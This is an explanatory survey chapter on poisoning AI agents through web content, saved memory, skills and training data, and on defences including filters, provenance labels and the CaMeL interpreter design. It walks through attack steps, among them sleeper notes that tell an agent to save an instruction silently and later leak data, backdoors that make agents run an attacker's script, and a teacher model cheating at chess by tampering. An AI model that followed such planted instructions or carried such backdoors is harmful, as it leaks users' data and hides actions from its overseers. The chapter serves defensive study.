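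The planted words contained no instruction. In one run, 12 words under a Reddit post praised an invented Mexican restaurant near Austin, and Co-STORM's report recommended it alongside real ones. The user had asked the agent to collect and pass on such opinions. The generation condition is also easier to meet here than in a factual quiz, because a restaurant can be added to a list of good ones without contradicting anything. The planted text was less effective for a financial product. Agents that received it named an invented cryptocurrency in only 0–30% of reports, compared with 45–100% for an invented roadside assistance service.

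The test favours the attacker in several ways. GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, wrote all the reports. The researchers picked their target pages from the agents' own search logs for these questions, which a real attacker would not have. They also assumed the new words would appear in the search snippet, but a comment at the bottom of a long thread might not. When they instead added about 130 words to the end of whole threads on three pages per topic, 18–31% of all reports named the invented item.

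For commercial agents, the researchers only counted citations, because an attack would have meant publishing falsehoods on the live web. Pages from the large user-edited platforms made up 12.1% of the sources Gemini Deep Research cited, but only 0.4% (3 of 748) of those OpenAI's agent cited. OpenAI's agent may therefore be much less exposed, although an agent can read a page without citing it.

After an early draft of the paper appeared, moderators of Reddit groups on medical supplements reported that people were already planting such content there, and changed their rules. Zhang and colleagues then gave Co-STORM 460 questions from these communities, with a planted mention of a nonexistent compound. The compound appeared in 46 reports, or 10%.

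In the "agenda seeding" attack described by Luo and colleagues, web pages introduce a made-up measure of quality on which the attacker's product does well. The agent then searches for that measure and compares products by it. In 3,520 simulated research runs, the attacker's product became the top recommendation in 16–28% of reports, while ordinary promotional text and planted instructions had almost no effect on the same budget. Becoming the top recommendation is harder than being mentioned, which may be why promotional text did so much better in the tests by Zhang and colleagues.

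### From a web page into memory

A poisoned web page affects an agent only when a search returns it. If the agent saves the page's content to its own memory, the attack can continue without the page.

The first attack of this kind needed a lot of help. Chen, Xiang and colleagues (2024), in *AgentPoison*, assumed an attacker who can write a few examples into the agent's store. Each example pairs a request containing a trigger phrase with a harmful action. The attacker searches for a phrase that minimises

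L_uni + λ · L_cpt

where L_uni falls as requests with the phrase move away from the clusters of normal requests, L_cpt falls as they move closer to one another, and λ sets the balance between the two. Two further constraints keep the phrase readable and make the harmful action likely. A request with the phrase then lands in an otherwise empty region of the embedding space, where the poisoned examples are its nearest neighbours, and normal requests never come near them. On three agents, which drove a simulated car, answered questions and handled health records, the search returned poisoned examples 82% of the time and the whole attack succeeded 63% of the time.

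The attacker still needed access to the store and a way to get an unusual trigger phrase into the user's request. MINJA (Dong et al., 2025) removed the first requirement by planting entries through ordinary queries to the agent. This matters when an agent stores several people's conversations in one memory. The attack on the ChatGPT Mac app needed neither access to the store nor a trigger phrase, because the app saved the attacker's instructions to memory.

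Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Plant, Persist, Trigger*, call this general pattern a sleeper attack and tested it on seven models. In their memory tests, a planted item takes the following route:

1. The user makes an ordinary request, and a tool returns a result that contains the attacker's text. The text asks the agent to save a note before it reports back, and not to mention this.
2. The agent saves the note with its own memory tool and answers the user. Nothing harmful has happened yet.
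3. The user makes another ordinary request. The agent's standing instructions tell it to review its memory first, so it reads the note.
4. The agent acts on the note while it deals with the new request.

The note can be an order for the agent to carry out later, such as sending the user's account balance to a stranger the next time it sends an email. It can also be an order with missing details that the agent must get from the user. In one simulated run, a user asked an agent to find coffee shops. The agent first asked for the names of a private code repository and a collaborator, gave the collaborator access to the repository, and then listed the coffee shops. Finally, the note can be a false fact with no order, because the user gives the order later, as Ana would by asking her assistant to pay a printer whose saved account number is false.

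### Success by model and by store

Li and colleagues compared three places where the planted text can survive: the conversation so far, a memory of saved notes, and reusable skills that the agent can edit. In a fourth version, nothing was stored, and the attacker tried to trigger the harmful action during the first request. The table combines all three kinds of note, with 474 cases per cell.

| Model | Nothing stored | Conversation | Memory | Skills |
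|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 17.3% | 60.5% | 72.8% | 71.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 9.1% | 46.8% | 45.4% | 88.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 16.7% | 45.8% | 31.4% | 47.3% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 1.9% | 25.5% | 36.9% | 47.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 5.7% | 54.0% | 27.8% | 17.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.5% | 16.2% | 20.5% | 39.9% |
| Qwen3.5-Flash | 1.5% | 29.7% | 8.0% | 5.5% |

The attacks in the first column almost never succeeded against GPT-5.4 and Qwen3.5-Plus, but the memory attacks succeeded in 20.5% and 36.9% of cases, respectively. The low figures for some weaker models may partly reflect limited ability rather than resistance. Qwen3.5-Flash, for example, often failed to save the note.

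The columns differ in the wording of the planted text as well as in the store, so they don't cleanly compare stores. The memory tests also made the retrieval condition trivial to meet, because the agent was told to read all its notes at the start of every request. A system that searches its memory would have to find the right note among many. Both requests also came in the same session, so besides the note, the agent could probably still see the original text.

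In the cases that involved leaking private data, an attempt to leak it can fail. The next table covers the two kinds of note that contain an order, with 882 runs per row.

| Where the order was | Agent called a tool that sends data | Tool reported success | Run met the full test for a leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing stored | 8.6% | 8.4% | 4.8% |
| Conversation | 30.5% | 29.7% | 23.1% |
| Memory | 46.0% | 45.1% | 27.2% |
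| Skills | 47.7% | 46.4% | 33.0% |

The tools reported success on nearly every attempt, but they were simulated by a language model that was instructed to report success where it could. A real mail system with a list of permitted recipients might have refused. The last column is lower because the full test also checks details such as the data and the recipient. With false facts in memory, the agent called a sending tool in 94.6% of runs, the tool reported success in 79.2%, and 42.3% met the full test. In these runs, calling a sending tool is not a sign of an attack, because the user had asked the agent to share something.

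To check that the problem doesn't depend on simulated tools, the researchers repeated the attack in OpenCode, an open-source coding agent, with real files, databases and web requests in isolated test workspaces. The attack succeeded in 40.0% of 150 tasks with Qwen3.5-Plus and 39.3% with DeepSeek-V3.2.

### Why one session is too short a test

A test can miss a sleeper attack completely if it ends with the session in which the agent reads the hostile text, because the attack is meant to take effect later. Across the seven models, agents saved the attacker's instruction to memory in 84.1% of runs but carried it out in only 32.4%. In about half of all runs, the agent saved the instruction but did not carry it out, so it would have appeared to a tester to have resisted the attack even though the instruction was still in its memory.

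Li and colleagues took such runs by two of the models and sent another ordinary request in a new session. Among Qwen3.5-Plus runs with a saved order, the share in which the attack succeeded rose from 41.0% to 85.6%. For false facts in memory, it rose from 60.7% to 94.3%, and for orders saved in skills, only from 27.2% to 28.6%. Some of the increase comes from giving the attack a second chance, but no new hostile text had entered.

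Users are unlikely to notice the attack, because six of the seven models still completed more than 60% of the users' genuine tasks while under attack. A monitor that inspects only the outside content the agent reads during the later request will also miss it, because the hostile text came in earlier.

*MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) is a test designed around this delay. It plants one poisoned tool result in one session, then gives the agent a series of ordinary tasks, each with a fresh context window, so the poison can reach a later task only through memory. It counts only what happens after the planting session, and reports both the share of runs in which the attack works at least once and the share of all later tasks in which it works. Suppose there are ten runs with 20 later tasks each. If the attack works once in every run, it reaches 100% of runs but only 5% of tasks.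 If it works in all 20 tasks of a single run, it reaches 10% of both. Together, the two rates distinguish an attack that affects many users occasionally from one that affects a single user repeatedly.

All five memory systems tested were vulnerable, though to very different degrees. Some systems extract separate facts, and others link notes or build a graph of people and things. Tailoring the planted text to the system raised the attack's success by roughly 2–31%.

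### Filters, votes and warnings

Filters for hostile text do badly against plain falsehoods. One common filter measures perplexity, which is high when a language model predicts a text poorly. It catches planted texts that a computer has optimised into gibberish. Zhang and colleagues found that their planted recommendations were more fluent than ordinary forum posts, so such a filter would have removed genuine comments first. Luo and colleagues report that detectors for injected instructions also failed against agenda seeding, which contains no such instructions.

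Other defences let the text in but change how much it influences the model. Zhurekbay and colleagues tested five of them against the single false update. The ranges in the table cover three sets of questions.

| Defence | Success on GPT-5.2 | Success on Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80–91% | 70–85% |
| Rewording the question before the search | 74–94% | 61–86% |
| Telling the model to be sceptical | 16–37% | 62–81% |
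| Filtering out texts that conflict with other evidence | 69–74% | 67–78% |
| Answering from separate groups of texts, then voting | 12–33% | 16–37% |
| Weighing the texts against the model's own knowledge | 4–8% | 45–58% |

The last defence looks excellent on GPT-5.2, but it was tested on general knowledge questions, and a large model has already learned most of the answers. It would do little for Ana, since no model has learned whether her printer delivers on time. Voting doesn't depend on prior knowledge, but it needs the genuine texts to outnumber the planted ones, and Marlow's five versions would win every vote. Dahal and Xiong add that a defence can make a system give the attacker's answer when it would have avoided that answer undefended. Such cases can go unnoticed when the overall attack success rate falls.

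Li and colleagues compared three defences against poisoned memory on four models. General advice in the prompt to treat stored notes with caution lowered average attack success from 31.8% to 21.4%. A guard model that added a warning to suspicious tool results lowered it to 19.8%. The most effective defence, a guard that also examined each note before the agent saved it and could block it, lowered it to 16.4%. They don't report how many genuine notes this guard blocked. It also has to judge each note by its text, which doesn't show whether a claim such as "the printer has a new account number" is true.

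### Who may write, and where a note came from

Restricting who can edit a store works against AgentPoison, whose attacker writes to the store directly. It fails against a sleeper attack because the agent, again a confused deputy, saves the note with its own valid permission.

On the web, the equivalent restriction is to ignore pages that the public can edit. Zhang and colleagues blocked Co-STORM from using eight such platforms, and this stops the attack as they ran it. They say that blocking lowers the quality of the reports, but the average score fell only from 4.30 to 4.26 out of 5. They reasonably doubt that the score captures what readers lose when reports leave out people's first-hand experience of a product. An attacker can also still use a site that isn't on the list.

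A provenance label keeps the source but marks what kind of source it is for the model. Luo and colleagues tested labels on their research agents and found that the reports did not get worse. An attacker could still get past the labels by planting the same claim on several sites, so that it seemed to have independent support. Labels are harder to preserve in memory, because many memory systems rewrite what they store. A sentence from a stranger's email can become a short note about the user's preferences. The label survives only if the software keeps it in a separate field that the model cannot edit, and copies it to every note based on the original.

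### Expiry and clean-up

Deleting notes after a fixed time would limit how long a planted one could do harm, but the time would have to be short. Li and colleagues tested false facts on Qwen3.5-Plus and delayed the triggering request until the twentieth interaction. The attack's success rate fell from 62.7% to 40.7% when the false fact was only in the conversation, but from 49.3% to 42.7% when it was stored in memory and from 68.5% to 63.1% when it was stored in skills. They leave the lifetime of poisoned entries to future work. Expiry would also delete useful notes. A printing firm's account number may be years old and still correct, and an assistant that has forgotten it would have to take the number from an email.

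A planted note can also keep affecting an agent after the note expires. Yang and colleagues distinguish persistence, in which the original poisoned entry stays in memory, from propagation, in which the poison gets into new entries. An agent that follows a planted instruction may routinely record what it did. The new entry has a recent date and comes from the agent's own activity, so neither an expiry rule nor a search for the attacker's email will catch it.

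Clean-up after an attack therefore has to cover everything derived from the first poisoned entry. Yang and colleagues can identify the first poisoned entries in their tests by comparing the memory before and after the session in which they planted them. But an operator who discovers a false account number in November may not know that it arrived in August. Restoring a copy of the memory from July would remove the false number, but also every genuine note added since then.

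A more precise method would record which entries the agent had read when it wrote each new one, and delete only the descendants of the bad entry. This works if the agent reads a few relevant entries per task. The agent in Li's tests read its whole memory before every request, so every later entry would count as a descendant, and the operator would lose as much as if they had restored the old copy. The operator would also have to check the agent's skills, and no change to the memory store can recover a payment already sent.

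## Two hundred and fifty documents: poisoning what a model learns from

Training-data poisoning changes the model itself. Training adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine what it writes, and each document shifts many of them slightly. If a developer later finds a poisoned document, deleting it from the dataset doesn't reverse those shifts. A poisoned web page or memory entry leaves the weights unchanged, so it stops affecting the model once an operator deletes it.

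Training has two main stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token in a huge amount of text, mostly from the public web. In post-training, developers use smaller, more carefully chosen datasets to teach it to follow instructions, refuse harmful requests and use tools. Pretraining is the easier target for an outsider, since anyone can publish a web page.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that about 250 documents were enough to poison a model at every size they tested. Researchers had previously assumed that an attacker needed a fixed share of the pretraining text, such as 0.1%, which for a large model means a very large number of documents. The study was a joint project of Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute.

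### Gibberish on demand

Souly and colleagues trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters (weights). They used about 20 tokens of text per parameter, which is the best use of a given computing budget according to a common rule of thumb. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount. In each case, they scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the training text. They ran every combination three times, for a total of 72 models.

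Each poisoned document contained up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger, the word SUDO in angle brackets, and then 400 to 900 random tokens. The documents were meant to create a backdoor that would make the model write gibberish after the trigger and behave normally without it.

To measure success, the researchers had each model continue 300 test passages with and without the trigger, and compared the perplexity of the results, the same measure that some filters use to catch planted gibberish. For a text of N tokens, it is

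PPL = exp( −(1/N) · Σ log p(tᵢ | t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁) )

where p is the probability that a model gives to each token after reading the ones before it. A rise of more than 50 meant that the text had visibly degraded. With 250 poisoned documents, the rise was over 200 at every model size by the end of training. With 100 documents, the attack failed at every size.

### A constant number against a constant share

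The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contain 420,000 tokens. The smallest model read 12 billion tokens and the largest read 260 billion:

420,000 / 12,000,000,000 = 0.0035%

420,000 / 260,000,000,000 = 0.00016%

The backdoor still worked in the largest model, where about one training token in 619,000 was poisoned, compared with about one in 29,000 in the smallest. The table shows how this differs from what an attacker would need if success depended on the poisoned share of the training text.

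| | 600 million parameters | 13 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Documents that sufficed | 250 | 250 |
| Documents in a constant 0.0035% share | 250 | about 5,400 |
| Documents in a constant 0.1% share | about 7,100 | about 155,000 |

If poisoning required a constant share of the training data, larger models would be safer, because an attacker would have to plant more documents as the dataset grew. With a constant number of documents, the attacker's work stays the same while the number of pages to plant them on increases. Souly and colleagues suggest that larger models learn from fewer examples, which could offset the poisoned documents' smaller share of the data.

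The pattern also held in fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller dataset. The researchers trained GPT-3.5 Turbo to answer in German after a trigger. It took between 50 and 90 poisoned examples to reach a success rate above 80%, whether the dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples in all. They fitted this curve to the results:

ASR = (2/n)^(0.9^β)

Here ASR is the attack success rate, n the size of the dataset and β the number of poisoned examples. On this curve, increasing the dataset from 1,000 to 100,000 examples raises the number of poisoned examples needed for 80% success by only about 17%. Souly and colleagues warn that other formulas could fit the same data, so the curve only summarizes these runs.

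Clean data can even strengthen a backdoor. In *Homeopathic Learning* (2026), researchers tried to make Qwen3-8B answer in German when the user's name was Michael. Training on 5,000 poisoned examples alone had no effect, but the backdoor appeared once they added clean ones. The share of poisoned examples mattered in this case. With the dataset fixed at 30,000 examples, the model answered in German most often (58.7% of the time) when 30% were poisoned, and never when all were. A developer who tests a suspicious batch by itself could therefore wrongly conclude that it is harmless.

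None of these studies tested 250 documents on models as large as today's leading ones, which have far more than 13 billion parameters. The 2026 pretraining experiments described below used models of at most 4 billion parameters, so they don't extend the result to larger models. Anthropic also considers it unclear whether the pattern holds for more harmful behaviour.

### Getting the documents in

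An attacker still has to get the documents into the training set. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated the chance that a stranger's comment on a web page would end up there. They multiplied three probabilities:

P = 0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013

About 3.4% of crawled pages had a comment section. Text-extraction software kept 71.9% of the comments on those pages, and 5.5% of the remaining pages passed the usual filters for language and quality. At this rate, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 random pages to place 250 comments. Most of those pages have no comment section, so the attacker would post only about 6,300 comments. The real number would be higher, because some sites block automated comments. Graf and colleagues simulated this and posted nothing on live sites.

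Their estimate is hard to combine with the 250-document result. Their comments averaged 37.5 words, while the documents in Souly's study averaged 1,680 tokens. Some developers also have a model rewrite web text before training on it. In Graf's tests, rewriting kept about two-thirds of planted false claims but removed gibberish, the only kind of poison for which 250 documents are known to be enough.

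Anthropic argues that the difficulty of getting data into the training set limits attackers more than the number of documents does. For example, an attacker who could guarantee that one page entered the training set could make that page longer.

### From gibberish to commands

An agent with a backdoor can run an attacker's program, which is more serious than a model writing gibberish. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested whether poisoning only the pretraining data could create such a backdoor. They pretrained three models on 100 billion tokens, then used clean data to turn them into command-line agents. The backdoor was a command that downloads and runs a script from the attacker's server. The attacker can change the script at any time without altering the model again.

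Hu's team used two triggers. One was a string of rare symbols, which the attacker has to put somewhere the agent will read it. The other was any file path containing the word "anthropic", which an Anthropic employee might type in an ordinary request. The team wrote the poisoned documents in two styles. Some imitated transcripts of an agent giving the command. Others looked like change logs or forum answers and stated as fact that the trigger calls for the command.

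The table gives the share of test requests on which the finished agent produced the command at least once in 32 tries, with 0.1% of the pretraining text poisoned.

| Trigger and style | 0.6 billion parameters | 1.7 billion | 4 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| File path, stated as fact | 13.1% | 51.9% | 92.7% |
| File path, transcripts | 0.0% | 0.3% | 3.2% |
| Rare symbols, stated as fact | 2.1% | 4.0% | 10.5% |
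| Rare symbols, transcripts | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

When the documents stated the rule as fact, the 4-billion-parameter agent produced the command on a single try 50.9% of the time with the file path and 1.8% of the time with the rare symbols. If every try with the rare symbols had the same independent 1.8% chance, at least one of 32 tries would succeed for about 44% of requests. The actual figure was 10.5%, so the successes were concentrated in a few requests.

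Without a trigger, the agents almost never produced the command, and they did as well as unpoisoned agents on tests of ability. Success rates rose with model size but also varied between training runs. For the mid-sized model, the file-path attack succeeded on 24% to 84% of requests.

These attacks took far more than 250 documents: at 0.1%, the poison was about 500,000 short documents. Hu and colleagues also tried 2,500 documents, which contain about 500,000 tokens, slightly more than the 250 longer documents in Souly's study contain. The largest agent then produced the command on 1.4% of requests in 32 tries. This suggests that a harmful action needs much more poison than gibberish does. But the figure comes from a single training run with the rare symbols, and the researchers did not test the much more effective file path at this dose.

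### A hundred bad records

Developers often fine-tune agents on records of what other agents saw and did at each step. Poison can be much more concentrated in such a dataset than in a copy of the web. In *Malice in Agentland*, Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025) first tested what happens when an attacker supplies some of the records directly.

One of their agents handled customer service for a simulated shop. In the poisoned records, a bland privacy notice appeared among a customer's details, and the agent then sent those details to an outside server before finishing the task. With 100 poisoned records out of 4,000, the trained agent leaked customer data in 97.1% of test tasks when the notice was present. With 80 poisoned records it leaked data in 1.0% of those tasks, and with 40 it leaked none.

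The trigger for a web-browsing agent was text hidden from human visitors. About 450 poisoned records out of 45,000 produced leaks in 99.1% of tasks, and 225 was the smallest number that had any effect. The poisoned agents completed about as many genuine tasks as agents trained on clean records, so a normal performance test would not have detected the poisoning.

### When agents write the training data

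The same study tested an attacker with no access to the training records. For the browsing agent, the attack works as follows:

1. A developer sends a capable model, the teacher, to explore websites and records what it does.
2. The attacker hides instructions on a page. The teacher follows them and sends data to the attacker's server, and the record shows it doing so.
3. Another model reads the record and writes down what task the teacher seems to have been doing. A further model scores how well the record fits that task, and the developer keeps only the records with high scores.
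4. The developer trains a cheaper model, the student, on those records.

The resulting dataset had 1,242 poisoned records out of 54,000. When the student later encountered the same hidden instructions, it followed them in 91.7% of tasks, compared with 41% before training. In the shop, where the instructions came from a compromised tool, 200 poisoned records out of 4,000 raised the rate from 17% to 100%. The trigger here is the prompt injection itself, so the training made the students much more likely to follow an attack that already worked some of the time.

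Boisvert and colleagues then screened the records with four guard models, which are trained to flag unsafe content. The best one caught 69.3% of the poisoned browsing records without flagging any clean ones, but only 9.7% of the poisoned shop records. Another caught 20.8% of the poisoned shop records but also flagged 50.3% of the clean ones, largely because customer service involves addresses and card details. Guard models that monitored the trained agents at work did little better, and the attack still succeeded in at least 84% of tasks.

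The researchers argue that the records left after screening, about 380 for browsing and 158 for the shop, would still be enough to plant the backdoor. This is plausible, but they did not train a student model on the screened data. They only compared these counts with the thresholds from their direct attack, which used a different trigger.

When a developer delegates writing a dataset to its own agents, an attacker can reach the dataset through them, even if nobody else can write to it. The teacher is then a confused deputy, tricked into using its write access for the attacker. The models that label and score its work check whether a record makes sense, not whether an outsider influenced it. Suppose the company behind Ana's assistant trains its next version on recorded sessions. If an instruction in a supplier's email fooled her assistant, the recording could help teach every customer's assistant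 to obey it, though experiments support only part of this scenario.

| Step | Evidence |
|---|---|
| A hostile page or tool makes a teacher write poisoned records | Shown on simulated websites and in a simulated shop |
| The records pass labelling and scoring by other models | Shown for one method of collecting browsing records |
| A student trained on them leaks data | Shown for models with 7 and 8 billion parameters |
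| A hostile peer agent poisons records through its replies | Inferred |
| Recorded customer sessions poison a commercial model | Inferred |
| A poisoned student writes poisoned records for its successor | Inferred |

The inference about peer agents is fairly safe, because their replies enter the context window just as tool results do. Unit 42's hostile research assistant got a financial assistant to buy shares nobody had asked for, and a log of that session would be a poisoned record. The inference about commercial models is weaker, because an attacker would probably need a hundred or more successful injections with similar wording, and the developer would have to select those sessions for training.

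### Does clean training remove a backdoor?

Developers nearly always train a model further after pretraining, and this sometimes removes a backdoor. The table shows how often the attack still worked afterwards.

| Study | Backdoor | Later clean training | Attack success afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Souly and colleagues | GPT-3.5 Turbo switches to German | 100 German questions with English answers | Under 30% |
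| Souly and colleagues | Pythia 6.9B switches to German | 2,000 examples of the same kind | Almost 0% |
| Souly and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B obeys harmful requests | 100,000 harmless examples | Almost 0% |
| Hu and colleagues | Qwen3 4B runs a command | Full post-training as an agent | 92.7% |
| Boisvert and colleagues | Qwen2.5 agents leak data | Up to 5,000 harmless examples | Over 90% |
| Boisvert and colleagues | Qwen2.5 7B leaks data | Reinforcement learning on 200 tasks | 99.6% |

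The German examples trained the model directly against the unwanted behaviour, but a developer who doesn't know about a backdoor wouldn't know which examples to write. In the last row, the model earned a reward for completing the customer's task, which an agent can do while leaking data. This training raised the agent's success on genuine tasks by about ten percentage points but left the backdoor intact.

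The two studies also differ in how much clean data they used and what share of the records was poisoned. Souly's had 20 times as many harmless examples as Boisvert's, and half or a quarter of the records behind Boisvert's "over 90%" result were poisoned.

Souly's team didn't test whether the gibberish backdoor survives later training, and none of their removal tests used realistic post-training. Hu and colleagues cite the Souly study as evidence that pretraining poison survives post-training, although its results suggest the opposite.

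Model size doesn't have a consistent effect either. Graf and colleagues planted comments that favoured one brand over a rival. In a model with 1.3 billion parameters, this raised the preference for the brand by 19 percentage points after pretraining, but by only 2.6 after clean instruction training. Their smallest model kept about 40% of the effect. In Hu's experiments, by contrast, the largest model had the strongest backdoor after post-training. One possible reason is that ordinary training affects a general preference but rarely affects a rule that applies only when a trigger appears. *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026) concludes that how an attacker trains a backdoor can influence whether it survives.

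A developer could also look for signs of a backdoor in the weights. Boisvert and colleagues tried a method that compares a model's weights before and after fine-tuning, finds the main directions of change, and flags tasks that activate them unusually strongly. It flagged every attack, but also 97% of the harmless shop tasks and all the harmless browsing tasks. The data the researchers used to define normal activity differed too much from the real tasks.

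### Traits hidden in numbers

A careful reader could find something wrong in all the poisoned data described so far, such as a run of gibberish, a strange rule or an agent sending data to a stranger. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues discovered that one model's data can pass a trait to another model without any such sign, which they called subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) summarises the basic experiment. A teacher model, instructed to be obsessed with an animal, continues sequences of numbers. A student trained on those numbers sometimes picks up the obsession, although the animal never appears in the data.

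The effect depends on the two models sharing a starting point. Cloud's group found that a preference for owls passed between models derived from the same base model, but not from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) tested preferences for three animals between Qwen and OLMo models in both directions and found no transfer. The paper explains the effect through steering vectors, which are directions in a model's internal activity that produce a trait. On this account, training on the numbers pushes the student's activity in the teacher's direction, which would have little effect in a model with a different internal structure.

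*Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, 2026) showed that backdoors can pass between models in this way too. The teacher model answered in French when a prompt contained a female name. A student trained only on the teacher's number sequences answered in French for 23.5% of such prompts and for none with male names. In another test, the teacher cheated at computer chess by tampering with the game. Students trained on its numbers tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the original model.

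In both tests, the students could learn from the probabilities the teacher gave to its 32 most likely next tokens, which carry much more information than the text alone. A company has those probabilities for its own models, but a stranger who posts text online doesn't supply them. All the students also trained with LoRA, a method that adjusts a small set of added weights, and *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes the effect to that method.

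A filter that checks the meaning of the numbers will find nothing, but other methods may work. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) describes earlier methods for identifying the suspicious part of a dataset, or looking for a hidden signal in the average internal activity that the data produce in a model. It also describes a way to keep a trait from appearing when a developer has several datasets for the same task and only a minority carry the trait.

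Subliminal learning is a difficult attack for an outsider, because the developer would have to train on a large amount of output from a model with the right starting point. The risk is more realistic inside a company that uses one version of a model to write training data for the next. If an earlier attack had given the first version a backdoor, the second might inherit it even if the company deleted every training record that showed bad behaviour. None of these studies tested that whole sequence. Using a teacher from a different model family would probably prevent subliminal learning, but the student could still learn from any bad behaviour visible in the records.

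## CaMeL: enforcing the boundary outside the model

A planted email, a forged record and a poisoned training set all do harm by getting a model to obey or believe the wrong text. Developers can train models to resist such text, or they can assume that somebody will eventually fool the model and limit what a fooled model can do. The two approaches are compatible, but security researchers disagree about how much to rely on training. CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind published in 2025, is a leading example of a limit outside the model. It uses an ordinary program to check every tool call, and no model can overrule that program.

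### How well models resist

The best models now ignore most planted instructions. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection*, Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5 reports no successful attack on its browser agent in 129 test scenarios. In a more general test by the security company Gray Swan, the attack success rate after 15 attempts was 2.0% for Opus 5, compared with 5.5% for Opus 4.8 and 2.6% for Mythos 5, whose score Anthropic had earlier called the best yet seen on that test.

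In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) ran 949 attacked tasks on each of five models with no added defence. The attacks succeeded 36.1% of the time against GPT-4.1, 1.5% against Claude Fable 5 and never against GPT-5.5. They succeeded only 2.1% of the time against Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, but that model completed little more than a quarter of its ordinary tasks, so it may often have been too weak to do what the attacker wanted.

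These are large improvements, but they come from fixed sets of attacks. Even if the 129 scenarios were a fair sample of real attacks, a true success rate of 2% could still have produced no successes. At that rate, an attacker who tried 1,000 companies would get into about 20 of them. Real attackers also adapt to the defence. In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues attacked twelve published defences with methods tailored to each. Their attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, and human attackers broke all twelve. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that GPT-5.5's perfect score may reflect only the attacks in their benchmark, since large-scale red teaming (attacking a system to test it) has succeeded against every leading model it has covered.

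Filters that screen text before the model reads it can also be evaded, and they remove useful text. Zhang and Lu (2026), in *ATrust*, tested a filter called PIGuard with GPT-4o on AgentDojo, a standard set of simulated office, banking, travel and chat tasks. The filter cut the success rate of attacks from 46.7% to 1.2%, but it also cut the share of ordinary tasks completed from 71% to 49%. On a harder benchmark, that share fell from 53% to 10%. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, argues that a 99% detection rate is a failing grade for any such defense, because attackers will look for the remaining 1%.

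### A planner, a quarantined model and an interpreter

Willison proposed the basis of CaMeL in April 2023, as a pair of models of which only one reads untrusted text and only the other can use tools. Debenedetti's team added a program that tracks where every piece of data came from. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe the resulting system, which works as follows:

1. The planner, a language model, receives the user's request and a description of the available tools. It writes a complete program for the task in a restricted version of the programming language Python.
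2. The interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It calls the tools and stores their results as variables. The planner never sees what is in them.
3. When the program needs a fact from untrusted text, such as an address in an email, the interpreter gives the text to a quarantined model. This model has no tools, and it has to answer in a set format.
4. The interpreter attaches a label to every value, recording its sources and the people permitted to read it.
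5. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs that tool's policy, a short piece of code that looks at the inputs and their labels and then allows or denies the call.

The labels follow the data through the program. If the program computes a value z from x and y, then

sources(z) = sources(x) ∪ sources(y)

readers(z) = readers(x) ∩ readers(y)

so z counts as coming from everywhere that x or y came from, and only people who may read both may read z. Computer scientists have studied such labels since the 1970s under the name of information-flow control. They replace the question of whether a text looks hostile with the question of where it came from, which software can answer reliably as long as nobody breaks the chain of labels.

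The trusted computing base is the set of components that must work correctly for a system's security guarantees to hold. In CaMeL it includes the interpreter, the labels, the policies and the underlying operating system. The quarantined model is outside it, because an email that fools this model can only make it return a wrong value. The planner is harder to place, because outsiders cannot inject text into it but its program determines which tools run. Hu and colleagues planted a backdoor whose trigger could occur in an ordinary request. A planner with such a backdoor could write a hostile program, and only the policies could then block it. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* therefore treats every model as untrusted and leaves the decisions to a reference monitor, a component that checks each action against the policy and that no action can bypass.

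### Sending the meeting notes to Bob

Suppose Ana tells her assistant: "Send the meeting notes to Bob. His address is in the notes." The planner writes a program of three steps:

```
notes = find_file("meeting notes")
address = ask_quarantined_model("What is Bob's email address?", notes)
send_email(to=address, body=notes)
```

Ana's file service lets three people read the notes: Ana, Bob and Carl, a contractor who attended the meeting. Carl can also edit them, and he secretly works for a rival studio.

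Carl first adds a line telling any AI assistant to send Ana's client list to the rival. An ordinary agent would read this line in the same context window as Ana's request and might obey it. In CaMeL, only the quarantined model reads the line, and that model has no tools. The program also has no step that opens the client list, so the attack fails without CaMeL having to block a tool call.

Carl then tries a line telling the assistant to give the rival's address as Bob's. This time the quarantined model follows the instruction, and the variable "address" contains the rival's address. Before the program sends the email, the interpreter checks the policy for sending mail, which requires that the recipient be permitted to read everything in the message. The rival is not among the three permitted readers of the notes, so the interpreter blocks the call. It could also show Ana the address and ask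 her whether to send the email. If Carl had put in his own address instead, the email would have gone out, but he can already read the notes.

With two separate models but no labels or policies, the rival would have received the notes. Debenedetti's team used a similar case to show the gap in Willison's original design. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) uses computer-checked definitions to work through a related case, in which an injection makes the quarantined model quote private notes in a reply to an outsider. If the notes carry a "private" label, the reply inherits it, and the policy can stop the email.

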